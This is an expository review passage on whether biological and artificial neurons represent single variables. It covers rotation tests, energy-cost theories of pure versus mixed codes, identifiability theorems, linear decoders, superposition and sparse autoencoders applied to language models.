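The match between two brains can drop under rotation even when individual neurons have no counterparts. Suppose every neuron in both brains fires more for high-contrast images, and this accounts for half of each neuron's variance, while the other half is unrelated to anything in the other brain. Any neuron in one brain then has a correlation of 0.5 with any neuron in the other. A random rotation reverses the effect of contrast in about half of the rotated units, so the average correlation falls to about zero. The brains would appear to share axes even though they share only an overall response to contrast. Checking whether matched pairs correlate better than random pairs would reveal the problem.

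A poor match between two networks' units can also be misleading. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, show that two networks can represent the same features but mix them differently in their units. If each unit in one network follows a single feature and each unit in the other blends n features equally, the best correlation between a unit in one and a unit in the other is 1/√n, or about 0.58 for three features. If units in both networks blend two features equally but share only one, the correlation is 0.5.

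Longon and colleagues tested this on small networks trained to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 units. Networks with different random starting points arranged their shared features differently across the units. The researchers then compared the networks using features recovered by a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Compared with using the units themselves, this sharply increased the match between networks with 16 or 32 units but reduced it for those with 8, perhaps because they had few features in common. Two brains with poorly matched neurons could therefore still represent the same things.

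### Modularity by neuron and by subspace

The neurons' axes could also be special if they separate the functions that a single network performs. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, distinguish three levels of modularity. At the neuron level, each function has its own neurons. At the orthogonal level, each has its own subspace after a rotation of activity space. At the linear level, separating the functions may also require stretching or skewing the space. The levels are nested, because regrouping neurons is a special case of rotation, and rotation is a special case of a general linear map.

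The researchers took their criterion from studies of brain damage. Two functions are separable if one injury impairs only the first and another impairs only the second, a pattern called a double dissociation. The researchers trained recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself, on 11 cognitive tasks. They compared responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with reporting which of two overlapping stimuli was stronger, two tasks with no computation in common.

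At each level, they looked for a transformation that put the activity needed for each task into its own block of coordinates, with a third block for everything else. They set one task's block to zero at every time step, reversed the transformation and measured how well the network performed both tasks. The separation score is high if zeroing each task's block impairs that task but not the other.

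| How the researchers divided the activity | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| By neuron, using how much each varied in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| By neuron, using the best assignment found by a search | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.08 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the networks with softplus activation functions, 74% of units varied mainly in one task, and removing them produced a double dissociation even before any rotation. In the networks with tanh activation functions, 30% of units looked specialized, but removing them damaged both tasks, so a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its function. Rotation recovered much of the separation, though even after a general linear map the tanh networks were less separable than the softplus networks were neuron by neuron. The softplus networks' slightly lower score after a general map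 probably reflects an imperfect search, since general maps include every rotation.

A flexible enough learned transformation might seem to separate almost anything. Removing a block and testing the network guards against this, because removing a block the network did not use would not hurt its performance. The two tasks are also an easy case, since tasks that share part of their computation should be harder to separate.

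Saha and colleagues extended the analysis to trained vision and language models, but with a weaker test. For vision, they learned one subspace for an image's content and another for its artistic style, using pairs of images that shared one but not the other. They then found each test image's 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace. The first two columns below show how many times more often neighbours shared the image's style in the style subspace than in the content subspace, and the equivalent ratio for content. For language, they separated grammatical structure from meaning and checked whether a sentence's nearest neighbour had the same structure or the same meaning. The last two columns show the relative advantage of the subspace for the property being tested over the other subspace, where 0 means no advantage and 1 means the other subspace never found a matching sentence.

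| Transformation | Style ratio | Content ratio | Grammar advantage | Meaning advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrouping neurons | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| General linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

Regrouping neurons barely separated content from style, while a general linear map separated them well. This held across several families of vision models but not in the ResNets, where no subspace retrieved style well. For meaning, a rotation did as well as the general map. The meaning results may be partly due to wording, since paraphrases often share words.

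These tests show that the models keep the two kinds of information in different subspaces, but not that they use them separately. Saha and colleagues suggest removing the content subspace and checking whether object recognition fails while texture judgments still work.

### Why the activation function matters

A unit in an artificial network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through its activation function. Tanh maps the total to a value between −1 and 1. The rectified linear function (ReLU) returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), is a smooth version of ReLU.

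Without an activation function, the next layer's weights could undo any rotation, and the axes would be arbitrary. But the function acts on each unit separately, so rotating the units' totals before applying it changes what the layer computes, even if we rotate back afterward. Suppose two ReLU units have totals of 3 and −1, so their outputs are 3 and 0. If we first rotate the totals by 45 degrees, they become about 2.8 and 1.4. Both are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them, and rotating back gives 3 and −1 instead of 3 and 0.

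Tanh also acts on each unit separately, but it is almost a straight line for small totals, returning 0.197 for 0.2. A layer that stays in this range has nearly arbitrary axes. Another plausible reason for the difference, which Saha and colleagues did not test, is that a tanh unit is most sensitive when its output is zero, so a unit that looks quiet still passes on any change in its input. A softplus unit with a total of −4 is nearly silent and passes on only about 2% of a change. Softplus networks can therefore switch off units that a task does not need by keeping them quiet, which does not work in tanh networks.

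Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that ReLU and softplus can force networks to share axes. Their argument applies to two networks whose activity matches up to a linear map at two successive layers. A ReLU unit's output bends where its total input crosses zero, and no linear map can remove a bend. If the networks still match after the activation function, their bends must be in the same places, so each unit that matters to the next layer must have a counterpart in the other network that differs at most in scale. For example, if a task requires at least 80 such units in a layer of 100, at least 80 must have counterparts.

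This makes linear regression partly usable as a test of the neurons' axes. A good fit at a single layer does not constrain the axes, but near-perfect fits at two successive layers can. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that, for networks without redundant units, a match at the last layer generally implies a match at the earlier ones. They leave open whether brains meet these conditions. In transformers, the architecture of most language models, the result covers two kinds of internal component but not the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds.

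Neurons are more like softplus or ReLU units than tanh units, because firing rates cannot be negative. This also limits which rotations a brain could implement. Suppose the colour cell and the shape cell fired at 0 or 20 spikes per second, instead of 10 or 30. Turning their square by 37 degrees would require rates of −4 spikes per second. The mixed cells would need a higher baseline, which would raise the pair's average total from 20 to 28 spikes per second. Some axes therefore require fewer spikes than others, which is a reason for the brain to favour them, and the tanh networks are a poor guide to how arbitrary the brain's axes are. But non-negative rates do not guarantee pure cells, since the prefrontal neurons described earlier mix variables extensively. Yamins and Nayebi's theorem does not predict pure cells either, because two networks could share axes that each blend several variables.

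### Which tests have reached the cortex

Rotation tests are most advanced in artificial networks. Kapoor and colleagues matched fMRI voxels between people across six parts of the early visual cortex, but did not rotate the responses. In the most favourable comparisons, 97% of matched voxels came from the corresponding area in the other person, compared with 88% or less with ordinary soft matching. Because voxels are coarse, these matches could reflect similar maps on the cortical surface rather than similar single neurons.

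Saha and colleagues also used fMRI, but they divided the artificial models' representations rather than the brain's activity. The style subspace better predicted activity in the early visual areas V1 and V2, and the content subspace better predicted activity in higher visual areas. In language areas, meaning predicted activity better than grammar did, and the undivided representation predicted it better than either. Earlier work had found no reliable separation of grammar and meaning in single voxels of these areas. Saha and colleagues did not test whether rotating the voxels' activity would reveal one.

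The closest single-neuron evidence in macaques comes from the recombined-cell control in the face-cell study, which changed the geometry along with the axes, and from Zhou and Klindt's inconclusive comparison of neurons in two monkeys. Neither is a rotation test. The removal test provides even less direct evidence about the cortex, because Saha and colleagues ran it only in recurrent networks. Silencing a group of neurons in an animal would test modularity only at the neuron level. Testing it at the subspace level would require suppressing one pattern of activity across many neurons while leaving the other patterns in the same neurons intact.

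## When theory predicts mixed neurons and when single-variable ones

Two brains can share axes even if every axis blends several variables, so shared axes do not explain why some neurons follow a single variable. A theory of these neurons must explain why a brain would use single-variable axes rather than any of the others that fit the same activity patterns. The statistics of the world alone cannot explain this.

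### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Suppose that photographs of faces differ only in the person's age, a, and in the strength of the smile, s. The two are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A network that sees the photographs but never the two numbers might end up with one unit for a and one for s. It might equally end up with units that follow

u = (a + s)/√2 and v = (a − s)/√2.

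A face with a = 1 and s = 1 would then have u ≈ 1.41 and v = 0. Because a and s follow independent bell curves with the same variance, u and v do too. For any rule that turns a and s into a photograph, there is another that turns u and v into the same photograph. Both descriptions therefore predict the same collection of photographs, and collecting more photographs will never help us choose between them.

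Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem extends beyond bell curves. For any two or more independent continuous factors, infinitely many one-to-one transformations make every new factor depend on every old one without changing the overall distribution. Suppose two factors are each spread evenly between two limits. Rotating them directly would turn a square of points into a tilted square, a detectable change. But one can stretch each factor into a bell curve, rotate the pair, and squeeze the results back into an even spread. The new factors are nonlinear blends of the old ones but are still independent and evenly spread.

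A method can therefore recover the true factors only if it has a built-in preference for some solutions and that preference suits the data. Locatello and colleagues point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) that real data may have enough structure for this to work. But when they trained more than 12,000 networks with six methods, including the β-VAE, on seven sets of images with known factors, the random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the method. They also could not pick out the good networks without using labels. Higgins and colleagues, in the face-cell study, favoured β-VAEs that learned the same units from different starting points. This assumes that networks agree more when they have found the true factors.

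### The cost of a baseline

Neurons cannot have negative firing rates, and spikes use energy. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) showed in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* that these two constraints together can favour one variable per neuron, which is one possible reason for brains to prefer single-variable coding.

Suppose two variables, s₁ and s₂, are each −1 or +1, with all four combinations equally common. A neuron that responds only to s₁ can fire at a rate of s₁ + 1, which is 0 or 2. The baseline of 1 is the smallest that keeps the rate nonnegative. The neuron's mean squared activity is (0 + 4)/2 = 2, and a second neuron for s₂ brings the total to 4.

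Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes the two neurons follow (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. Each of these can fall to −√2, so each neuron needs a baseline of √2. The first neuron's rates over the four combinations are 2√2, √2, √2 and 0, with a mean square of 3. The second neuron has the same four rates in a different order, so the total is 6. Both pairs place the four combinations at the corners of a square of the same size, but the mixed pair's total mean square is 50% higher than the single-variable pair's.

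Whittington and colleagues prove the general case for independent variables with variance σ² and values between −a and a. If M_jk is the weight of variable k in neuron j, the least energy that keeps all rates non-negative is

(1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σ_j Σ_{k≠l} |M_jk||M_jl|.

C is the total variance of the population, which they hold fixed so that the network cannot save energy by falling silent. The first term is the same for every code. The second penalizes every pair of variables that a neuron mixes, and it is zero only if each neuron follows at most one variable. In the example, a and σ are 1 and C is 2, so the first term is 4, and each mixed neuron adds 1.

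The formula assumes that every variable has a lowest value, because a neuron that linearly encoded a variable with a bell-curve distribution would need an infinite baseline. The formula also assumes that each neuron is a weighted sum of the variables, which rules out the stretch-and-squeeze blends in the impossibility proof.

A second theorem covers circuits that receive only blends of the variables and must reconstruct those blends. If the blending directions are at right angles and of equal length, and the readout weights have a fixed total size, the linear code with the least activity again has one variable per neuron. In simulations, small linear networks separated six independent variables only when they had non-negative rates and penalties on both activity and weights. Removing any one of these constraints led to mixed units. When the inputs were nonlinearly distorted, deeper networks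 had mixed units in their early layers but not in their later ones. Posani and colleagues found something like the reverse in mouse cortex, with specialized groups of neurons in primary sensory areas but not in more cognitive ones.

### Neurons with thresholds

Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the published proof of the second theorem. The proof did not assume that the code was linear, and the theorem is false without that assumption. The corrected version includes a counterexample in which two variables are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and u and v are the same 45-degree blends of them. Four neurons fire in proportion to the positive parts of u, v, −u and −v, so each is silent half the time and needs no baseline. Every neuron mixes both variables, but the total mean squared activity is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with readout weights of the same total size.

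Four neurons that fired for the positive and negative parts of the original variables would also have an energy use of 2/3, because the total is then the mean squared distance of the variables from zero, which a rotation doesn't change. So once neurons come in such on and off pairs, pure and mixed cells use the same amount of energy, as in the bell-curve example.

Mixed and pure neurons also tie on energy when the variables take values of −1 and +1. Applying the same recipe to the variables' 45-degree blends produces four neurons, each of which fires at √2 for one combination and is otherwise silent. Together they have an energy penalty of 2, the same as two pure neurons with readout weights of the same total size. A penalty of this kind therefore gives no reason to avoid the nonlinear mixing that lets a linear readout detect a match.

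Real neurons have thresholds, and the retina has separate on and off cells, so the loophole matters for brains. Whittington and colleagues rely on simulations for nonlinear networks, and single-variable units did emerge in those simulations.

### Which combinations ever occur

The linear argument works even if the variables are not fully independent. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, observe that a neuron's baseline depends on the lowest value its blend ever reaches. This value depends on which combinations of the variables occur, not on how often they occur. If s₁ and s₂ agreed on 95% of trials, the totals would still be 4 for separate neurons and 6 for mixed ones. The totals change when some combinations never occur.

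| Combinations that occur, equally often | Two separate neurons | Two neurons mixed at 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| All four combinations of −1 and +1 | 4 | 6 |
| All except (−1, −1), separate neurons must fire more for +1 | 16/3 | 4 |
| All except (−1, −1), separate neurons may fire more for −1 | 8/3 | 4 |
| Only (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 3 | 2 |

When the combination (−1, −1) never occurs, two separate neurons that fire for −1 need less activity than the 45-degree mixture, because each is silent in two of the three remaining conditions. The mixture still needs less activity than two separate neurons that fire for +1, since each of those is active in two of the three conditions, while the blend (s₁ + s₂)/√2 never falls below zero and so needs no baseline.

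The cost falls further, from 2.67 to about 2.49, if we make the two neurons that fire for −1 slightly weaker and add a weak third neuron that fires only when both variables are +1. The readout weights keep the same total size. The third neuron is mixed, so the lowest-cost linear code for these three conditions is at least partly mixed.

The last row favors mixing more clearly. Its two variables behave like the position of a joystick that moves left, right, up or down but never diagonally. They are never at their lowest together, so each blend falls no lower than −1/√2 and a smaller baseline is enough.

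Dorrell and colleagues turn this reasoning into an exact test for any set of data points. They centre each variable on its mean and draw an ellipse. Its shape depends on the correlations between variables and on how far each variable's nearer extreme lies from its mean. The most efficient linear code has one variable per neuron if and only if the smallest convex outline around the data encloses the ellipse. In both rows of the table, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which fits inside the square in the top row but extends beyond the diamond in the bottom row. If the data include every combination of the variables' extremes, the most efficient code always has one variable per neuron, however strong the correlations. Removing a single data point can change the prediction.

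The test concerns linear codes, so the exception for neurons with thresholds applies here too. It also assumes that the network reconstructs every condition perfectly, which is why a very rare combination counts as much as a common one. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some reconstruction error, the optimal codes ignored very rare combinations.

Their simulations suggest that the main prediction also holds in nonlinear networks. One network received an image with a single lit pixel and output which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. With an energy cost and non-negative rates, separate units represented region and position. Removing the corner combinations of region and position led to mixed units, while removing those along the diagonal did not.

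Networks that track rhythms showed the same dependence. If one signal is cos t and the other is cos 2t, the second is always at its maximum when the first is at either extreme, so two corners of their joint range are empty. Networks tracking these signals mixed them in the same neurons. When the ratio of the frequencies was irrational, the signals came close to every corner, and the networks coded them in separate neurons.

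### Testing the range condition against recordings

The best biological case comes from grid cells in the entorhinal cortex of rodents, which fire whenever the animal is at one of the points of a hexagonal lattice. In one experiment, rewards stayed in a few fixed places all day, and the lattice warped towards those places. In another, periods with rewarded locations alternated with periods of foraging for randomly placed food, and the lattice rotated but still coded only for position. Position and reward were correlated in the second experiment too, but any combination of them could occur.

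Dorrell and colleagues trained networks to output their own position and their displacement from a reward. The networks used separate units for position and reward, except when every simulated room had its rewards in fixed places, which led units to mix the two. The theory fits both experiments, but it was applied to them after their results were known, and the experiments differed in other ways. For example, Whittington and colleagues note that the animals with warped grids repeatedly ran the same routes.

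Prefrontal recordings are harder for the theory to explain. Bernardi and colleagues' monkeys met all eight combinations of context, value and action, so the range condition favours pure neurons, yet few neurons specialized. The theory assumes that downstream areas need only the variables themselves, but these monkeys also had to combine the context with the image to choose an action. Dorrell and colleagues accept that such nonlinear demands probably explain some of the mixing in the brain. The XOR task shows how much the prediction depends on what has to be read out. In that task, an energy cost pushed the population towards encoding only the XOR, because the animal did not need to keep colour or shape.

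Some of the mixing in recordings may also be an artifact of unmeasured variables. Dorrell and colleagues simulated an animal that tracked three objects whose positions were correlated. Each unit followed one object, but an experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would conclude that the units for the third were mixed.

### Learning many tasks

Labels are another way to choose between equally good descriptions. An animal that learns which berries are edible gets information about the variables behind their appearance. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, studied how learning from labels affects the geometry of a network's representations.

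They scrambled five hidden variables into a high-dimensional input. About 4% of its units were active for any given stimulus, and units responded to particular conjunctions of the variables. A linear readout that learned a variable from half of this input's range did much worse on the other half. They then trained networks on several yes-or-no tasks at once. Each task split the five-variable space with a randomly oriented flat boundary, so the correct answer depended on a combination of variables.

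A network trained on one task collapsed its activity onto a single line. With two tasks, it formed a two-dimensional abstract code for two combinations of the variables. Once there were at least as many tasks as variables, the code became abstract for every variable, and readouts trained on one half of the range worked on the other half. This also happened when the networks learned by reinforcement, using rewards instead of correct answers. The collapse under one task resembles the change in the XOR monkeys, who learned a single rule.

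Abstract geometry does not require single-variable neurons, as cells P and Q show. Training on many tasks explains why a population's directions might be clean, but it does not determine how individual neurons align with those directions.

### Four theorems about hidden variables

Zhou and Klindt prove what further conditions are needed for individual neurons, and not just directions in population activity, to represent single variables. In their setup, hidden variables generate the inputs through an unknown nonlinear process that loses no information, and the log odds of any label against another are a weighted sum of those variables. The theorems describe the network with m neurons and a linear readout that learns the labels with the lowest possible error. Let n′ be the number of independent weighted sums of the hidden variables that affect the labels.

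If m is at least n′, the part of the activity that the readout uses is a linear function of the hidden variables. The network has undone the nonlinear process, but each neuron may respond to any blend of those variables. Activity in directions that the readout doesn't use can take any form.

When there are fewer units (m) than relevant variables (n′), the best network generally distorts the hidden variables nonlinearly. In simulations with eight relevant variables, nonlinear networks outperformed linear ones when they had fewer than eight units, and the two performed equally well with eight or more.

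The theorem on single-variable neurons needs many more assumptions. The label comes first and determines the distribution of the hidden variables, as when someone thinks of a digit and then draws it. For a given label, the hidden variables are independent, non-negative, and exponentially distributed. Every label is equally likely and leaves the same total uncertainty about the variables. The network has non-negative rates, exactly as many neurons as hidden variables, and a fixed total variance of activity within labels. It also uses the least energy among networks with the lowest error. Under these assumptions, each neuron follows one hidden variable.

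In the last theorem, the neurons are mixed but the variables are still recoverable. The labels depend on the hidden variables through a smaller number of measurements. Only a few variables are active at once, and no two of these sparse patterns give the same measurements. If a network has at least as many neurons as measurements, it keeps enough information to recover every variable by searching for the sparsest explanation. This may be one reason sparse autoencoders work. In a simulation with 16 variables and 8 units, an algorithm that never saw the true variables recovered them with an average correlation of about 0.86 when one was active at a time. The correlation dropped when two or three were active.

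### How far the assumptions reach

The theorem about single-variable neurons is seriously limited because it requires equal numbers of neurons and variables. A brain area usually has far more neurons than the variables anyone would list. The extra neurons create directions that the readout ignores, and activity can be nonlinear in those directions, as it is for the on and off cells in Whittington and colleagues' counterexample.

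Zhou and Klindt tested how sensitive the result is to other assumptions by training networks on five hidden variables. They matched each variable with a different unit, choosing the best matches, and scored each network by the average correlation across the pairs. With all the assumptions in place and a penalty on large weights, the score was 0.994.

| Change to the simulation | Score |
|---|---|
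| None | 0.994 |
| Units may have negative activity | 0.968 |
| No penalty on large weights | 0.83 |
| Each variable's sign flips with probability 0.1 | 0.77 |
| Each variable's sign flips with probability 0.5 | 0.05 |

Non-negative variables mattered far more than non-negative units. The features in the face-cell studies can be positive or negative relative to the average face, so the theorem does not cover them in that form.

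All four theorems also assume that the world has a definite list of hidden variables. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that this is controversial and argue that it is enough to make the weaker assumption that someone can extract the features from the data. They offer some evidence that networks combine features linearly. In an image-recognition network, the response to a picture of an elephant plus the response to a pink ball came close to the response to a picture of both. The same held for photographs of a cat and a dog, but adding the raw pixels did not work.

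Zhou and Klindt's only test on neurons compared the inferotemporal cortex of two macaques and was inconclusive. Even a clear positive result would not have shown that a neuron followed one hidden variable, because two monkeys could also share axes that each mix several variables.

### Competition between neurons

Competition between neurons, like an energy constraint, could select the neurons' own axes. In many cortical circuits, excitatory neurons drive inhibitory ones that suppress nearby excitatory neurons, and in the extreme case only the most active neuron in a group fires. Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein (2026), in *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*, combined this competition with training on many tasks.

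The researchers study hidden variables that are categories, such as one of five colours. The network has one group of units per variable, and in each group the strongest unit outputs 1 and the rest output 0. A linear readout of these units has to solve a set of tasks varied enough to depend on every variable. The researchers prove that if the groups match the variables in number and size and the network solves every task perfectly, each group represents one variable and each unit represents one category.

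For example, with two groups of two units, one group could signal colour and the other whether colour and shape match. This code separates all four conditions, but shape is then the XOR of the two groups' signals, which a linear readout cannot compute. If some task requires shape, one group has to signal colour and the other shape. Rotating the axes does not help, because each unit can output only 0 or 1.

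Such networks are hard to train. With five variables of five categories each and 30 tasks, only three of five runs solved the tasks perfectly, and those three agreed with the theorem. Softer competition left groups without a clear winner and did not separate the variables. Inhibition in the cortex may well be closer to this softer version. Strict competition should also produce distinct groups of neurons, which Posani and colleagues found in only three of the mouse cortical regions they tested.

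### Conditions and predictions

The table lists the conditions for each theory's prediction. The rows on a flexible readout and a single rule come from the earlier work on prefrontal cortex.

| Conditions | Predicted code | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled data and no other constraint | None: pure and mixed neurons fit equally well | Locatello and colleagues |
| Linear code, non-negative rates, energy cost, and all combinations of the variables' extremes occur | One variable per neuron | Whittington and colleagues; Dorrell and colleagues |
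| The same, but enough extreme combinations never occur | Some linearly mixed neurons | Dorrell and colleagues |
| Non-negative rates and energy cost, but neurons have thresholds and outnumber the variables | Pure and mixed neurons can cost the same | Whittington and colleagues |
| A linear readout must be able to learn any classification of the conditions | Nonlinear mixed neurons | Rigotti and colleagues |
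| One rule to learn, with an energy cost | A single direction for the rule's answer | Wójcik and colleagues |
| At least as many varied tasks as variables | Abstract geometry, with no prediction for single neurons | Johnston and Fusi |
| Fewer neurons than relevant blends of hidden variables | Nonlinear distortion | Zhou and Klindt |
| Non-negative hidden variables, equally many neurons, non-negative rates and energy cost | One variable per neuron | Zhou and Klindt |
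| Few hidden variables active at once, and enough neurons for the measurements that affect the labels | Neurons may be mixed, but a sparse search recovers the variables | Zhou and Klindt |
| Categorical variables, many tasks, and strict competition within matching groups | One category per neuron | Gutheil and colleagues |

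## What it takes to read a variable out of a population

Several of these theories predict neurons that mix variables, so watching one cell at a time may not reveal what a population represents. An experimenter can instead choose a variable, collect examples labelled with its value and fit a decoder to them. The other main approach is to have an algorithm propose features from unlabelled activity, after which people can work out what those features mean.

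### Fitting a decoder to labelled examples

To read colour from a population, an experimenter records the neurons on many green and blue trials and codes green as 0 and blue as 1. A regression then finds a weight for each neuron and a constant, so that the weighted sum of firing rates plus the constant is as close as possible to the code. The experimenter tests the weights on trials that the regression did not use.

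Pure neurons give this procedure no advantage when the noise is equal in every neuron, because rotating the weights along with the activity leaves the weighted sum unchanged. The same is true of ridge regression, which also penalises the sum of the squared weights. Lasso is different because it penalises the absolute values of the weights, and so favours directions that involve few neurons.

A decoder's weights are a poor guide to what each neuron responds to. The linear mixed cell's rate minus the shape cell's rate gives the colour, so a decoder that uses these two cells gives them equal and opposite weights. But the shape cell fires at the same rate for green and blue, and the decoder uses it only to cancel the effect of shape on the mixed cell's rate.

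### The price in labels

The number of labelled conditions an experimenter needs depends on how the code combines variables. With n yes-no variables, there are 2ⁿ conditions. In an additive code, each neuron's average rate is a baseline plus a fixed effect for every variable whose value is "yes". The experimenter can determine this code from n + 1 condition averages, taken from the condition where every answer is "no" and the n conditions with a single "yes". The other averages can be found by adding and subtracting these. For cells P and Q, the average rates for the blue square (22, 6) plus those for the green diamond (18, 34) minus those for the green square (6, 18) give the rates for the blue diamond (34, 22).

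If a population code has no structure relating its responses across conditions, the experimenter can't predict the response in one condition from the responses in others and has to measure them all. Codes in which pairs or triples of variables interact require an intermediate number of measurements.

| Code | Averages needed for 10 variables | For 20 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 11 | 21 |
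| Additive plus interactions between pairs | 56 | 211 |
| The same plus interactions among triples | 176 | 1,351 |
| Unstructured | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

These are counts of conditions, and each condition needs many trials because responses are noisy. An additive model of ten variables also fits eleven averages perfectly whether or not the code is additive. For example, the match cell fires at 20 for a green square and 0 for a blue square or a green diamond, so an additive model fitted to those three conditions predicts −20 for a blue diamond, where the true rate is 20. Only conditions left out of the fit can expose such an error, which is why tests of cross-condition generalization matter.

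Reading out a single variable may take even less. Two averages give the direction for colour, and a readout along it is enough if the other variables' directions are at right angles to it. Otherwise the experimenter also has to measure those directions to cancel them.

### Accurate decoders that miss the mark

A decoder can be accurate and still point in a direction that the system ignores. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why by splitting activity into its principal components, which are uncorrelated directions. Regression without a penalty gives each direction the weight

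w = cov / σ²,

where cov is the direction's covariance with the variable and σ² is the variance of the activity along it. Dividing by the variance magnifies quiet directions. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and a covariance of 5, and another has a variance of 0.01 and a covariance of 0.01, which might be an accident of sampling. Their weights are 0.05 and 1. Ridge regression adds a constant to the divisor. If that constant is 1, the weights become about 0.05 and 0.01, so the louder direction counts for more.

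The researchers tested this in Llama-2-7B, a language model, with 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", so the model's next digit gives the decade of birth. They fitted decoders for birth year to the 4,096 activity values at the end of the name. They then replaced the component of one person's activity along a decoder's direction with another person's value, and checked whether the predicted decade changed to the other person's.

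| How the researchers chose the direction | Decoding error | Error in the decade after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Regression without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Optimised on the swaps themselves | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The most accurate decoder was useless for changing the answer, since the error was 13.7 with or without the swap. Part of its accuracy was overfitting, because 4,096 weights can remove about half the error on 8,000 examples of pure noise. But overfitting to a sample doesn't fully explain why the decoder failed to change the answer. In a small transformer, Emneby and colleagues fitted the decoders to every possible input sequence of up to eight symbols, and regression without a penalty again found directions with almost no effect on the output. The ridge decoder did much better in both networks, but the researchers had picked its penalty by looking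 at the results of interventions, which someone recording from a brain can rarely do.

### Superposition

Even an additive code can be hard to read if it has more variables than neurons. Superposition fits the extra variables in by using overlapping directions of activity space, which can work if few variables are active at once. Longon and colleagues explain this with pictures of cats and cars. Most pictures contain neither, and features that rarely occur together can share a neuron. The example below has three features and two neurons, whose rates are relative to a baseline.

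| Objects in the picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Ball | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tree | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| Dog and ball | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Ball and tree | −1 | 0 |
| Dog and tree | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| All three, or none | 0 | 0 |

The two neurons distinguish every picture with one or two objects, but a picture with all three looks the same as an empty one. A readout for "dog" can be trained on two kinds of picture, dog with ball and ball with tree. The difference between the neurons' responses to the two gives weights of 1.5 and 0.87, with a threshold of 0. A picture of a dog and a tree then scores 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, which is at the threshold, so the readout is at chance. A better linear readout exists, since neuron 1 exceeds 0.25 whenever there is a dog with at most one other object, but training on these pictures did not find it.

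Someone who knew the three directions could work out which objects are in the new picture without training on it, by searching for the smallest set of objects whose directions add up to (0.5, −0.87). If no feature can be negative, the answer is a dog and a tree. Zhou and Klindt's theorem on mixed neurons relies on this kind of sparse search.

When a population encodes many features, an accurate linear readout may not exist. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) considers a network that encodes a million concepts, of which 100 are active at any time. Ignoring constant factors, the network needs about 920 units for a sparse search to recover the active concepts, and about 20,000 for a linear readout to do so. A typical transformer has 4,096 units, so it could hold concepts that no linear readout can extract reliably.

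### Finding features without labels

In practice nobody knows the directions in advance, so an algorithm has to learn them as well. The idea has roots in neuroscience. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers in the 1990s decomposed natural images into sparse combinations of basic patterns and found a surprising match with cells in the primary visual cortex. A sparse autoencoder applies the same idea to the activity inside a network. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write it as

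f = σ(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

The encoder turns an activity pattern x into a long list f of feature values, and the activation function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder rebuilds the pattern as x̂ by adding up one direction in activity space for each active feature. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on active features.

People then have to work out what each feature means, usually by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly, guessing what they share, and checking the guess on new inputs. Sparsity makes the guessing easier. Klindt and colleagues, in their 2025 account of superposition, describe an earlier study of word representations in which people had to spot the word that did not belong with the others. They succeeded 92% of the time with sparse dimensions and 46% with ordinary ones. With an autoencoder, labelling therefore comes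 last and requires one name per feature, however many conditions there are.

The features an autoencoder finds depend heavily on the sparsity assumption. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no method that only reconstructs the activity can reliably separate two features that always occur together. The sparsity penalty can also merge separate features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes additively. An autoencoder could use six features, with two active for any object, or nine features such as "blue square", with only one active. The second solution is sparser, so a large enough autoencoder tends to learn it. For ten yes-no variables, the same substitution would replace 20 features with 1,024, losing the saving in labels that comes from coding each variable separately.

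### Whether the features are the right units

Leask and colleagues tested how much an autoencoder's features depend on its size. They trained eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They then moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had missed information. Others made it worse because they duplicated features it already had.

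They also trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the one with 49,152 features. It broke many features into parts. A feature for Albert Einstein became a combination of scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini, another language model, was given descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature from five candidates 73% of the time. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so the parts do not fully account for the features. The researchers conclude that no single size of autoencoder finds a complete list of indivisible features, and advise users to choose the size that suits their task. They studied two language models and no very large autoencoders.

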